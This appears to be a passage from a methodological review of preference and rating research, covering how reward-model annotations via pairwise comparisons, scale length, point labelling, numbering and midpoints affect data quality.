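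Comparisons do not remove biases that favour one of the two answers, such as a preference for the longer one. A preference for the answer on the left is easier to handle, because an analyst can add a constant to the model for it, as sports statisticians do for home advantage.

Comparisons also provide no zero point. Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the predicted choices stay the same. For reward models, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that a different constant can be added to the scores for each request without changing any preference probability. A 69% win rate may come from two excellent answers or from two that recommend a fatal dose. To find out whether the better answer is good enough, a developer has to ask for an absolute rating or include an answer of known quality in the comparisons.

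The distances also don't show how much a difference matters. Thurstone's unit is based on how often people confuse two items, and people can easily notice a trivial flaw. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two pairs of answers where nearly everyone agrees on the better one. The worse answer has an obvious spelling mistake in one pair and dangerous medical advice in the other, but the Bradley-Terry model assigns the same gap to both pairs.

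This matters when training improves some answers at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum imagine one model that corrects a critical medical error, worth 100 units, and a second that is better on two other requests by 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons but is much less useful. They prove that no training method using only better-or-worse choices can find the preferred model for every possible set of preferences and candidate models. Some additional assumption is therefore needed about how to trade one request against another, though the theorem doesn't imply that comparisons usually pick the wrong model.

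Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five people gave more than 25,000 such judgments. On held-out data, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. The amounts were therefore not just noise, though a model trained on amounts has an obvious advantage in predicting them. No money changed hands, so it is uncertain whether the amounts measure importance. Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley-Terry because the amounts did not follow a logistic distribution. This is weaker evidence, because Bradley-Terry specifies the noise within a pair but not how large the gaps are across pairs.

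### Testing for one line and one shared scale

A cycle is the clearest sign that a single scale cannot describe a set of preferences. Suppose annotators rank three answers from best to worst as A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on tone. An annotator who chooses the answer that wins on two of the three criteria will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three equally large groups, each caring about one criterion, would produce the same cycle by majority, although every individual is consistent. Each answer would win one pairing and lose the other by two to one, so a Bradley-Terry model would give all three the same score. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that language models' pooled choices can likewise look incoherent because they combine several coherent orderings.

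But noise causes cycles too. If annotators judge each pair in the 69%, 69% and 84% example once, with fresh impressions each time, they will produce a cycle about 16% of the time, even though the answers lie on one line. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, reports that three AI judges produced cycles at rates of 4.7% (GPT-4o), 12.2% (Llama-4) and 15.3% (Gemini-2.5). Tossing a coin would give at least 25%. These rates alone can't show that the judges lack a single order of quality. Repeating the comparisons would help settle this, as would measuring the size of the violation. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) points out that a simple count treats a 49% preference for A over C as being as bad as 0%, although the first is almost consistent.

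The layout of the form may also cause cycles. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) studied language models' own choices rather than their judgments of answers. Models with a strong preference for one position were more likely to choose in cycles. Cycles were rarer among more capable models (a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models).

Cycles can help detect factions among annotators. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, uses groups of five raters and four designs. Random rankings would produce a cycle in the majority preferences 21.1% of the time. A lower rate suggests that raters share one order, with some noise, and a higher rate suggests groups with different but consistent tastes. Some factions produce no cycle, however. If half the annotators want short answers and half want detailed ones, the win rate is about 50%, just as it would be for two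 answers nobody can tell apart. Thurstone had this danger in mind when he made Case II conditional on a group not "split in some curious way". Mixture models can give each faction its own scores, but Fang and colleagues call them notoriously difficult to analyse.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a formal test of whether scores on a single scale can explain a set of comparisons. They estimate the scores from half the data, use them to predict the win rates in the other half, and compare the prediction error with the error in data simulated from the model. On votes from the chatbot leaderboard, both Case V and Bradley-Terry fitted well for small groups of chatbots. The error exceeded the test's limit in about 10% of random splits for these groups, but in about 60% for a group of 21. Makur and Singh suggest ranking chatbots in groups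 of about nine.

Their test doesn't identify the cause of the misfit. They recorded which answer came first, so a bias towards one position would worsen the model's fit, as would a cycle of preferences. A significant misfit also doesn't necessarily mean that the ranking is badly wrong.

### When ratings carry more information

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that ratings are guaranteed to contain all the information in comparisons, and more, only if both formats have the same noise. They gave online workers seven tasks, such as estimating ages from photographs, and randomly assigned each worker to give numbers or to compare pairs. On six of the seven tasks, choices derived from the numbers had more errors or disagreements than direct choices. The difference was largest for the areas of circles, at 17% for derived choices and 6%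 for direct ones.

The theory asks how much lower the noise must be for comparisons to win. There are d items and a budget of n judgments. A rating equals the item's quality plus normal noise with standard deviation σ_c, while a comparison follows Case V with noise σ_o. The measure is the average squared error per item that the best possible method can guarantee in the worst case. For ratings it is simply the variance of an average of n/d ratings:

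Error from ratings = dσ_c² / n

For comparisons, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, an earlier version of the work, prove upper and lower limits:

0.0008κ × dσ_o² / n ≤ error from comparisons ≤ (5/κ²) × dσ_o² / n

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)[1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)], and B is the furthest any item may be from the average. Both formulas contain the ratio d/n, so which format is better depends on the two noise levels and the spread of quality, not on the number of items or the size of the budget.

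The result holds only when the budget is large, every pair gets the same number of comparisons, and the analyst knows σ_o and B. It also assumes that ratings have no rounding and no differences in leniency, which favours ratings. The limits are too far apart to show where one method becomes better than the other. When B equals σ_o, the upper limit is more than 500 million times the lower one.

Comparisons lose the most information relative to ratings when one answer is much better than the other. Suppose a person either rates two answers without rounding or chooses between them, based on the same impressions. If the answers are almost equally good, the choice provides 64% as much statistical information about the distance between them as the two ratings do. This falls to 44% when the better answer wins 84% of the time, and to 13% when it wins 98%. Very unequal pairs are therefore a poor use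 of a budget, which is why some school assessments choose pairs adaptively.

Shah and colleagues also estimated the items' true values from the answers of five randomly chosen workers per format, repeating this 100 times. For distances between cities, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with ratings. For counting spelling mistakes, where comparisons had been only slightly less noisy, the errors were almost the same, at 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with ratings. Shah and colleagues recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise before choosing. This is harder for model answers, because most have no agreed true quality.

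## Experiments on the number of scale points

In simulations, scales of roughly four to seven points work best, but the exact number depends on how quickly extra points make a scale harder to use. Experiments on real respondents can test this. Most find that two or three points are too few for reliable scores, but their results differ for scales with more than five points.

### One restaurant on eleven scales

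Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, 134 of them students at the University of Leicester, to rate a shop or restaurant they knew. Respondents first gave the place an overall score from 0 to 100. They then answered the same five questions, on matters such as promptness and cleanliness, on eleven different scales presented in random order. Ten of the scales had from 2 to 11 points, and on the other, respondents wrote a number from 0 to 100. All the scales had verbal labels only at the ends, "very poor" and "very good". One to three weeks later, 129 of the respondents completed the whole questionnaire again.

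| Points | Correlation between test and retest | Correlation with the overall score | How well the scale let people express their feelings (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 63.7 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 63.4 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 69.0 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 68.8 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 72.9 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 76.0 |
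| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 73.1 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 79.3 |

Retest reliability rose until eight or nine points and was significantly lower at 101. This fits the idea that people use very fine scales less consistently, but people also wrote a number on the 101-point scale instead of circling one. The peak at eight or nine points suggests that consistent use becomes harder only slowly as points are added.

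Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten points and consider the popularity of five-point scales less justified. Their tests of the scores' reliability, validity and power to discriminate between respondents don't support that judgment of five-point scales. On some of these tests, the two-, three- and four-point scales did significantly worse than longer ones, but the five-point scale never did. It did significantly worse than the scales with seven or more points only when respondents rated how well each scale let them express their feelings.

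The third column of the table shows criterion validity, which is how closely scores agree with a separate measure of the same thing. None of the differences in that column was significant. The criterion was also weak, because it came from the same person in the same questionnaire. Someone who rates everything generously would give high scores on both measures.

Two features of the experiment probably made short scales look better than they would in annotation. Respondents rated different places, some presumably excellent and some awful, and such places are easier to tell apart than two competent answers. The validity figures also use the total of the answers to five questions, so even the two-point scale had six possible totals, whereas a single two-point rating has only two possible scores.

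Respondents also rated the scales themselves. They found the two-, three- and four-point scales the quickest to use, but gave the two-point scale only 17.8 out of 100 for letting them express their feelings. They rated the ten-point scale highest overall, closely followed by the seven- and nine-point scales. Preston and Colman suggest five or even three points when respondents are under time pressure, which may suit annotators with hundreds of answers to rate.

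### Higher reliability without higher validity

MeasuringU's *Is a Three-Point Scale Good Enough?* describes an earlier experiment in which Matell and Jacoby (1971) gave 360 psychology students each one of eighteen versions of a 60-question survey of values. The versions had from 2 to 19 answer options. The number of options affected neither reliability nor validity, and Matell and Jacoby concluded that researchers could collapse answers from long scales into two or three categories without harm.

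With about 20 students per version, each estimate was very imprecise. A reliability of 0.85 measured on 20 people has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.65 to 0.94, which includes all the retest figures that Preston and Colman obtained. Questionnaire length also matters, because many coarse answers can add up to a fine-grained total.

Simms, Zelazny and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?*, gave 1,358 undergraduates the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item personality questionnaire. Each group answered on two neighbouring scale lengths, such as two and three points, according to the University at Buffalo's press release *Strongly agree* (2019). Scores were less precise with two to five options than with six, and precision did not improve beyond six. Criterion validity did not follow this pattern, so only the precision results favour six options over five.

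Donnellan and Rakhshani (2023) later found much the same in three experiments with a common self-esteem questionnaire, reported in *How Does the Number of Response Options Impact the Psychometric Properties*. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly answers to related questions correlate, was lowest with two options, but adding options did not consistently improve validity.

*Does the Number of Response Options Matter for the BFI-2?* (Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer version of the Big Five Inventory on samples of 893 and 1,213 people. Alpha was again generally lower on shorter scales, and validity did not change systematically. But the differences in alpha disappeared with ordinal alpha, which estimates the consistency of the continuous impressions assumed to lie behind the answers. Apparently, respondents' impressions were about as consistent on short scales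 as on long ones, but rounding made the recorded answers less consistent. A reward model learns from the recorded answers, so rounding still makes its training data less consistent.

*Spurious Reliability Increase?* (Hubatka, Cígler and Elek, 2026) compared numbers of response options using a questionnaire about height, because height, unlike personality or self-esteem, has an objective measure to check the scores against. The questionnaire measures height indirectly, with statements such as "A lot of trousers are too short for me", and each of 846 people answered versions with two, six and ten options. Reliability was lower with two options than with six or ten, but the scores tracked people's actual height equally well in all three versions.

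Hubatka and colleagues suggest that the extra reliability may be spurious because it comes from response styles. For example, two equally tall people might answer eleven such questions on a six-point scale, with one always picking the strongest option that fits a tall person and the other always picking the next strongest. Their totals would be 66 and 55. This difference appears in every question and would probably recur in a retest, so it counts as reliable, but it has nothing to do with height. With yes/no options, they would get the same total.

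The unchanged validity is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems, because the differences in reliability on the height questionnaire were small, and a small gain in reliability should barely affect validity anyway. In classical test theory, a measure's correlation with a criterion is proportional to the square root of its reliability. If reliability rose from 0.85 to 0.90, a correlation of 0.83 with actual height would rise only to about 0.85.

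*Researching response-scale format effects in questionnaires* (Cígler, Ježek and Rečka, 2024) reports that, after controlling for actual height, the six- and ten-option scores still had more in common with each other than with the two-option scores. Shared response styles would produce this pattern, so the result gives the explanation more direct support.

Response styles inflate reliability in this way when an analyst compares different people, for instance by pooling ratings from several annotators who each rated different answers.

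*How do questionnaires measure?* (2026), an account of the height experiment published by INPSY, the researchers' institute, suggests asking more questions instead of offering more options, because people answer yes/no questions faster. An annotation form could likewise replace one long scale with several yes/no questions, as long as each is relevant to the quality the developer wants to measure.

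### Agree/disagree questions

The strongest evidence against long scales comes from questions that ask whether people agree with a statement. *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree-Disagree Scales* (Revilla, Saris and Krosnick, 2009) analysed four experiments in the European Social Survey, with more than 45,000 respondents in 23 countries. The statements concerned immigration and people's feelings about their lives.

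The experiments used a multitrait-multimethod design, in which researchers ask people about several topics and repeat the questions in a different answer format. A statistical model then uses the correlations across topics and formats to divide the variance in the answers into parts due to opinions, the answer format and random error.

Every respondent answered each question twice, about an hour apart, and randomly assigned groups got different formats the second time. Revilla and colleagues define the quality of a question as the share of variance in its answers that comes from the opinion it is meant to measure. Quality equals reliability (the share of variance that isn't random error) multiplied by validity (the part of that share that comes from the opinion rather than the format).

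| Measure | 5 points | 7 points | 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.717 | 0.716 | 0.709 |
| Validity | 0.753 | 0.555 | 0.531 |
| Quality | 0.533 | 0.394 | 0.383 |

Quality was significantly lower on seven-point scales than on five-point scales, and hardly changed between seven points and eleven. Reliability stayed the same, so random error did not cause the drop. On the longer scales, more of the consistency in people's answers came from their own ways of using the scale, which a retest alone would not have revealed.

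Format effects can also make separate qualities look related. Revilla and colleagues calculate from these averages that if two opinions truly correlate at 0.4, the answers would correlate at 0.39 on a five-point scale and 0.48 on a seven-point scale, with 0.32 of the 0.48 coming from the shared format. Similarly, if annotators rate accuracy and clarity on the same long scale, the two could seem more closely linked than they are.

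The comparison of five points with seven is seriously flawed because the five-point scales had words at every point, while the longer ones had words only at the ends. Revilla and colleagues corrected for this using an estimate from an earlier meta-analysis, but the correction raised the quality of the seven-point scale only to 0.424. The correction may not fit, because that meta-analysis did not separate agree/disagree questions from other kinds. The comparison of seven points with eleven avoids the labeling problem, since both scales had words only at the ends, and it shows no gain from the longer scale. Revilla and colleagues' 2014 article still recommends five points.

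Agreeing with a statement also requires an extra step, translating an opinion into a level of agreement. A person who thinks immigration is extremely bad for the economy may disagree that it is "bad", because the word is too mild, and so give the same answer as someone who thinks it is good. Revilla and colleagues suspect that a longer scale allows more of these personal interpretations. They expect direct questions, such as "How good or bad is it?", to benefit from more points, but they had too few experiments to test this. Their advice therefore applies to annotation forms that ask for agreement with "This answer is helpful", and less clearly to forms that ask how helpful the answer is.

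### Why the results conflict

*A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* (DeCastellarnau, 2017) is the broadest review of rating scales. It draws on 88 publications and classifies 23 characteristics of scales, such as the number of points and the use of smiling faces. According to the review, 11 characteristics affect data quality, 4 do not, and the evidence on the other 8 is missing or unclear.

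Scale length is among the eleven characteristics, but this means only that enough studies found some effect. DeCastellarnau did not weigh studies by size or consider whether an effect was good or bad, so studies that favour five points and studies that favour eleven both count as evidence that length matters. DeCastellarnau also warns that journals may be more likely to publish studies that find an effect. The review is inconsistent on another characteristic, the order of the verbal labels, reporting an effect in the text but none in the summary table.

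The review is more useful for explaining why findings conflict. Studies that separate agree/disagree scales from direct questions tend to find that quality does not improve beyond five points for agree/disagree scales, but rises between seven and eleven points for direct questions. Longer scales also usually have fewer verbal labels, so differences between short and long scales are often partly due to labeling.

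The choice of quality measure also affects the results. Any stable habit, including a response style, raises test-retest reliability, whereas a multitrait-multimethod analysis tries to remove the part due to format. Coarse rounding lowers the correlations between answers. Ordinal alpha removes much of this effect, but Revilla and colleagues deliberately kept it by using ordinary correlations, and the five-point scale still did best in their data.

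### Where "about seven" comes from

The psychologist Percival Symonds proposed seven categories in 1924, arguing that they gave the best agreement between raters. George Miller gave the number wider appeal in 1956. As Preston and Colman summarize his argument, people can distinguish only about seven levels, plus or minus two, of something that varies in a single respect. More categories should therefore add little information.

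Miller's argument supports a rough upper limit on scale length but doesn't show that seven points is best. His examples included tones that differ only in pitch, while model answers differ in accuracy, clarity and much else, so the limit for annotators could be different. "Seven, plus or minus two" also covers five to nine, so it can't settle the choice between a five-point and a seven-point scale.

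*Response Options*, an online overview, lists one review of the experiments that recommends five to eight options, another that recommends five to nine, and a third that considers seven probably optimal. Seven is a reasonable choice, but the experiments give little reason to replace a five-point scale that already works.

MeasuringU quotes a survey textbook by Don Dillman and colleagues (2014) that generally recommends four or five categories, because respondents can keep only a limited number in mind. This is a good reason for short scales in telephone interviews, where people have to remember the options, but a weaker one for annotation on a web form, where the options stay on the screen.

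## Experiments on labelling every point or only the ends

Many experiments on scale length also varied the labels. Other experiments kept the length the same and compared fully labelled scales, which have words at every point, with endpoint-labelled scales, which have words only at the ends. Most of these experiments found that full labels lead to fewer extreme answers, but their results differ on whether full labels make ratings better.

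### One helpfulness scale in two versions

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. The model gives a method that works, but doesn't mention testing it on a hidden corner first. An annotator rates the answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 on a form that labels only 1 ("not at all helpful") and 5 ("extremely helpful"), so she has to decide what 2, 3 and 4 mean. She takes 3 to mean moderately helpful and gives the answer a 3. A colleague with the same opinion of the answer takes 3 to mean neither helpful nor unhelpful, and gives it a 4.

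If the five points are labelled "not at all", "slightly", "moderately", "very" and "extremely helpful", both annotators choose "moderately". They may still disagree about how much help counts as moderate, but not about whether the middle of the scale is neutral. In the threshold model, the labels have brought the annotators' thresholds closer together.

Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert (2010), in *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles*, argue that people choose labelled options more often because they notice them more. With labels only at the ends, an annotator may give any excellent answer a 5. If 4 is labelled "very helpful", she may save 5 for outstanding answers. If her threshold for a 5 moves from 1 to 1.5 standard deviations above average quality, the share of answers she rates 5 falls from 16% to 7%, even though her opinion of them hasn't changed.

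### Agreement, extremes and contradictions

Weijters and colleagues surveyed 1,207 Dutch-speaking men from a Belgian online panel. They randomly assigned each man to one of eight formats, with 4, 5, 6 or 7 points and labels either at every point or only at the ends. The men said how far they agreed with 21 statements on unrelated subjects, so anyone who agreed with nearly all of them was probably showing a habit. The researchers calculated two response styles from these answers:

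Net acquiescence = ln[(agreements + 1) / (disagreements + 1)]

Extreme responding = ln[(answers at the ends + 1) / (other answers + 1)]

Labelling every point rather than only the ends raised net acquiescence by 0.17 on the model's scale and lowered extreme responding by 0.44. Format explained only 11% of the variance in net acquiescence and 15% in extreme responding.

The men also responded to three pairs of oppositely worded statements about a GPS device and its brand, such as "I love this brand" and "I find this a very bad brand". Weijters and colleagues counted a contradiction when someone agreed with both statements in a pair or disagreed with both. In a separate item, the men indicated whether they would like to try the product.

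| Points | Contradictions, ends labelled | Contradictions, all labelled | Would like to try it, ends labelled | Would like to try it, all labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.3% | 61.8% | 50.3% | 60.6% |
| 5 | 22.8% | 10.5% | 24.5% | 38.6% |
| 6 | 64.5% | 56.6% | 44.2% | 51.0% |
| 7 | 38.4% | 14.9% | 27.3% | 42.7% |

On the five- and seven-point scales, full labels cut contradictions by more than half. On the four- and six-point scales, which have no midpoint, contradictions rose slightly on one and fell slightly on the other. This suggests that the men were not really contradicting themselves. Someone who doesn't care about a GPS brand can sensibly reject both statements in the example, and far more answers were double disagreements (39%) than double agreements (2%). A midpoint labelled "neutral" gives such people an obvious answer to choose. The improvement may therefore come from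 a clearer midpoint rather than more careful answering.

The last two columns show that full labels increased the share of men who wanted to try the product at every scale length, by 7 to 15 percentage points. A company that reports how many users find its chatbot helpful could get a similar rise by adding labels. But Weijters and colleagues attribute the shift to people's wish to seem agreeable, which probably matters less when an annotator rates a model's answer than when she responds to a statement.

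Labelling's effect on agreement is also less certain than its effect on extreme answers. In *The Effect of Labeling and Numbering of Response Scales on the Likelihood of Response Bias*, Moors, Kieruj and Vermunt (2014) gave members of a Dutch household panel one of five versions of a questionnaire. All five used seven-point scales, according to MeasuringU, and the questions were about the environment and risky driving. Endpoint labels again produced more extreme answers than full labels, but acquiescence did not differ significantly between the versions. Moors and colleagues used equal numbers of positively and negatively worded statements and a statistical model that estimates both response styles together. Weijters and colleagues counted agreements with a mixed set of statements, and this difference in method may explain the conflicting results.

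### Are full labels more reliable?

DeCastellarnau counts most of the studies in her review as showing that full labels increase reliability. One of these studies, by Jon Krosnick and Matthew Berent, is weaker support than it appears. For an early report of the work, *The Impact of Verbal Labeling of Response Alternatives and Branching* (1990), they interviewed 63 people in Columbus, Ohio, twice, about a month apart. On five political questions, people gave the same answer both times in 61.9% of cases with full labels and 38.5% with endpoint labels.

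The gain came from people with moderate views. Among those who first placed themselves at 2 or 6 on the seven-point scale, 62% repeated their answer when every point was labelled, compared with 28% when only the ends were. People who first chose 1 or 7 were no more consistent with full labels. We would expect this pattern if labels clarify the points between the ends.

However, the fully labelled questions also used branching, in which interviewers first asked which side people were on and then how strongly they felt. Krosnick and Berent concluded that branching accounted for the whole improvement. MeasuringU reports that in a face-to-face survey in the 1993 article that separated the two changes, people repeated 57.8% of their answers with full labels and 58.9% with endpoint labels when there was no branching. The study therefore supports splitting a judgment into two steps more than it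 supports labelling every point. An annotation form could do this by asking which of two answers is better and then, on a second line, by how much.

*Should I Label All Scale Points or Just the End Points for Attitudinal Questions?* (Maitland, 2009) cites a comparison by the sociologist Duane Alwin as evidence for full labels. In American election surveys, 11 fully labelled seven-point questions had an average reliability of 0.719, against 0.506 for 26 endpoint-labelled ones. But the two groups contained different questions, and Krosnick and Berent note that the same surveys measured party identification with labelled, branching questions and opinions on policy with endpoint-labelled scales. Some of the gap may therefore come from branching or from the subjects of the questions.

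Maitland also describes a larger analysis by Willem Saris and Irmtraud Gallhofer, covering 1,023 questions from 87 multitrait-multimethod experiments. Full labels improved reliability but had no significant effect on validity. By contrast, MeasuringU reports that an older analysis by Frank Andrews, based on six North American surveys with 7,706 respondents, found below-average data quality when every category had a label, which Andrews had not expected. Taken together, the studies suggest that full labels are more likely to raise reliability than to lower it, but probably by less than Alwin's figures indicate.

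Eye tracking gives some idea of how people use the labels. *How Do Respondents Attend to Verbal Labels in Rating Scales?* (Menold, Kaczmirek and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments with 47 people each, one on five-point scales and one on seven-point scales. Reliability was higher when every point was labelled, even though people seemed less likely to look at any given label when there were more of them. In *Rating-Scale Labeling in Online Surveys* (Menold, 2020), people looked at more places on the screen and took longer to answer when a scale had numbers instead of words. With numbers, reliability was also lower and some expected relationships with other measures did not appear.

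Full labels can also slow people down, however. MeasuringU describes a 2007 web experiment in which people took about 0.7 seconds longer per question when every point was labelled than when only the ends were. This difference should shrink as annotators get used to a scale.

Much of this research also measures the wrong kind of consistency for annotation. Krosnick and Berent checked whether the same person repeated an answer, and Alwin likewise compared answers over time. By that test, the two annotators who rated the wine-stain answer would both look perfectly reliable if one always gave it a 3 and the other always gave it a 4. These studies didn't measure agreement between different people, which is where full labels should help most.

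Experiments in which people rate something other than themselves are more relevant, and MeasuringU summarizes several. In a 1990 experiment, students read 36 psychiatric case histories and rated how disturbed each patient was, and fully labelled scales worked better. A 1972 experiment found no significant difference in reliability when people rated jobs. In a 2019 experiment, 546 people rated their company's email software on scales with either full labels or only numbers, and the average ratings did not differ significantly. The 1990 experiment is the closest to rating model answers, because the students had to read a text and judge it. MeasuringU suggests that detailed labels in such a task work more like a marking guide than an ordinary rating scale.

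### Predicting other measures, and the spacing of labels

Weijters and colleagues also ran a follow-up survey to see which kind of scale gives answers that better predict what people say they will do. They asked 226 people in Britain how likely they were, from 0% to 100%, to do each of ten activities in the next two weeks. Later in the questionnaire, people rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they liked each activity. Half saw a scale with labels at every point, and half saw one with labels only at the ends. The researchers dropped one activity because the two groups happened to differ in how likely they were to do it.

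For all nine remaining activities, people's liking predicted their intentions better with endpoint labels. Liking explained 47% of the variance in intentions on average, against 36% with full labels. The figures were 66% and 34% for going to the gym, and 69% and 68% for playing computer games.

The percentage question also had words only at its ends, so people may have used it much like the endpoint-labelled scale. Weijters and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely, because people typed in the percentage and did other tasks between the two sets of questions. A 2008 study described by MeasuringU had a similar result. When people rated how likely they were to recommend a company, endpoint-labelled scales predicted their reports of past recommendations better than fully labelled scales did.

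The choice of labels may be a bigger problem. The fully labelled scale in the follow-up read "strongly disagree", "slightly disagree", "neutral", "slightly agree" and "strongly agree". Someone who simply agreed had to choose between "slightly" and "strongly", and the step between those two is probably larger than the step from "neutral" to "slightly agree". *Selecting Response Anchors With Equal Intervals for Summated Rating Scales* (2020) measured how far apart people consider such labels. In several studies, scales with unevenly spaced labels had consistently weaker correlations with other measures than evenly spaced ones. The poor result for full labels in the British survey may therefore be partly due to the wording of those labels.

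Endpoint-labelled scales avoid this problem because, as Maitland notes, consecutive numbers at least suggest equal steps. Weijters and colleagues also think that responses on such scales fit linear models better. But raters may still not see the steps as equal, and each rater has to decide what the middle points mean.

Weijters and colleagues recommend different formats for different purposes. They suggest labelling every point when reporting averages or percentages, because a reader then knows what a 2 meant to the person who chose it. They suggest the same when developing a new questionnaire with reversed items, where contradictory answers would cause trouble. For correlations and regressions they prefer labelling only the endpoints. In each case they advise five points for the general public and seven for students, who are more used to questionnaires. They call this framework preliminary,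 and the advice on correlations is its weakest part because it rests on the follow-up survey.

Labelling every point seems better when a developer pools ratings from several annotators, since the annotators need to mean roughly the same thing by a 3. Maitland reports that labels improve data most among less educated respondents, so full labels may also help when annotators vary in education. The labels should be evenly spaced in meaning and the scale should be short, since it is hard to find adjectives for more than five or six points, according to the survey methodologist Floyd Fowler, whom Maitland quotes.

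### Numbers can change what the labels mean

The numbers on a rating scale can affect people's answers even when the words at its ends stay the same. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991) report a split-ballot experiment in which interviewers asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life. Everyone saw an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful", but it was numbered from 0 to 10 for some people and from −5 to +5 for others.

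On the 0 to 10 scale, 34% of people placed themselves between 0 and 5. Only 13% chose the equivalent points, −5 to 0, on the −5 to 5 scale. The average was 6.4 on the first scale and 7.3 on the second, after converting the second to 0 to 10.

Schwarz and colleagues explain that people use the numbers to work out what the words mean. "Not at all successful" suggests an absence of success next to a 0, but outright failure next to a −5. Someone with an ordinary career may accept the first description but not the second, and so choose a higher point on the −5 to +5 scale.

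When 101 students rated either themselves or their parents, the scale's numbers affected both kinds of rating about equally, so a dislike of giving oneself a negative score probably doesn't explain the effect. In a third experiment, 22 students read another person's rating of his satisfaction with his health and guessed how often he had seen a doctor in the past month. They guessed 2.2 visits on average if he had chosen −4 on the −5 to +5 scale, and 1.0 if he had chosen the equivalent 1 on the 0 to 10 scale. The sample was small, but embarrassment can't easily explain this result. *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* (Schwarz and Hippler, 1995) found the same kind of effect in mail and telephone surveys where people rated six politicians, so it isn't limited to ratings of oneself or one's family.

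Negative numbers can also leave much of a scale unused. In the German survey, about 85% of people chose one of the five positive points on the −5 to +5 scale, while about 63% chose one of the top five points on the 0 to 10 scale. If most model answers are at least somewhat helpful, annotators could likewise give mostly positive ratings on a scale with negative numbers and rarely use the lower half.

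Schwarz and colleagues recommend negative numbers when the low end of a scale means the opposite of the high end, and numbers starting at zero when the scale measures the amount of one quality. If a helpfulness scale runs from −2 to +2 and −2 is labelled "not at all helpful", an annotator might take that label to mean harmful and give a useless but harmless answer a −1 or a 0. If the developer wants −2 to mean harmful, the label should include the word "harmful".

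## Experiments on midpoints, "don't know" and agreeing

A label such as "neither helpful nor unhelpful" marks the middle of a scale as neutral, but some people who choose it have no opinion, and others have one that they don't want to work out. Survey researchers have tested whether to offer a midpoint and whether to add a "don't know" option. They have also studied agree/disagree questions, which produce misleading answers for some of the same reasons.

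### Offering a midpoint

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran split-ballot experiments, published in 1980 and 1981, in which interviewers offered a middle answer to only some respondents. One question was whether marijuana laws should become stricter, less strict or stay "the same as now". Another was whether the United States gave too much foreign aid, too little or "the right amount". When interviewers didn't offer the middle answer, they still recorded it if someone volunteered it. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports that offering the middle answer increased its share by 10 to 20 percentage points. In similar experiments that Graham Kalton and others published in 1980, the increase was 15 to 49 points.

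In Schuman and Presser's experiments, the extra middle answers came from both sides in proportion, so the balance between the sides stayed the same. A tie option in pairwise comparisons might work the same way. Suppose annotators prefer model A's answer to model B's in 60% of comparisons when they have to choose. If 20% of judgments become ties, drawn in proportion from both sides, A wins 48% and B wins 32%, so A still wins 60% of the comparisons that have a winner. But the balance shifted in two of Kalton's three experiments with three-point scales, so a developer can't assume that a tie option will leave it unchanged.

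These experiments cannot show which version is more accurate, as Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) point out in *Middle alternatives revisited*. Middle answers would become more common whether the midpoint spared neutral people from taking sides or let people with an opinion save effort. The middle answers in the early experiments were also definite positions, such as keeping the marijuana laws as they are. "Neither agree nor disagree" is different because someone who has never thought about a subject can truthfully choose it.

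### Asking people what they meant

Sturgis and colleagues asked people why they had chosen the midpoint. In 2008, interviewers asked each of 3,113 people in Britain one of three questions, about the performance of the European Commission, the importance of Britain being at the forefront of nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified (GM) food outweigh its dangers. Each question had five options, with "neither/nor" in the middle. The answer card did not list "don't know", but interviewers recorded it when someone said it.

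Anyone who chose the midpoint then had to say whether they had no opinion, had an opinion that was right in the middle, or meant something else. Those who meant something else explained their choice in their own words, and coders sorted the explanations.

| Question | Chose the midpoint | Said "don't know" | Midpoint choosers with no opinion | Midpoint choosers with a middle opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
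| European Commission | 30% | 29% | 79% | 18% |
| GM food | 27% | 18% | 69% | 26% |
| Nanotechnology | 12% | 30% | 84% | 13% |

On all three questions, most people at the midpoint had no opinion. Men were more satisfied than women with the European Commission, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once these midpoint answers were counted as "don't know". This is partly because the analysis then covered 479 people instead of 735, but the estimated difference also fell, from 0.30 to 0.18 on the model's scale.

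Sturgis and colleagues found that people who used the midpoint to hide their lack of opinion were generally more interested in the subject than people who said "don't know" straight away. If they had been satisficing, they should have been less interested. On the European Commission, 46% of the midpoint group said they were fairly or very interested in politics, against 30% of the "don't know" group. On GM food, the figures for interest in science were 36% and 24%. The difference for nanotechnology, 38% against 32%, was not significant. The researchers conclude that people who feel they ought to have an opinion use the midpoint to save face.

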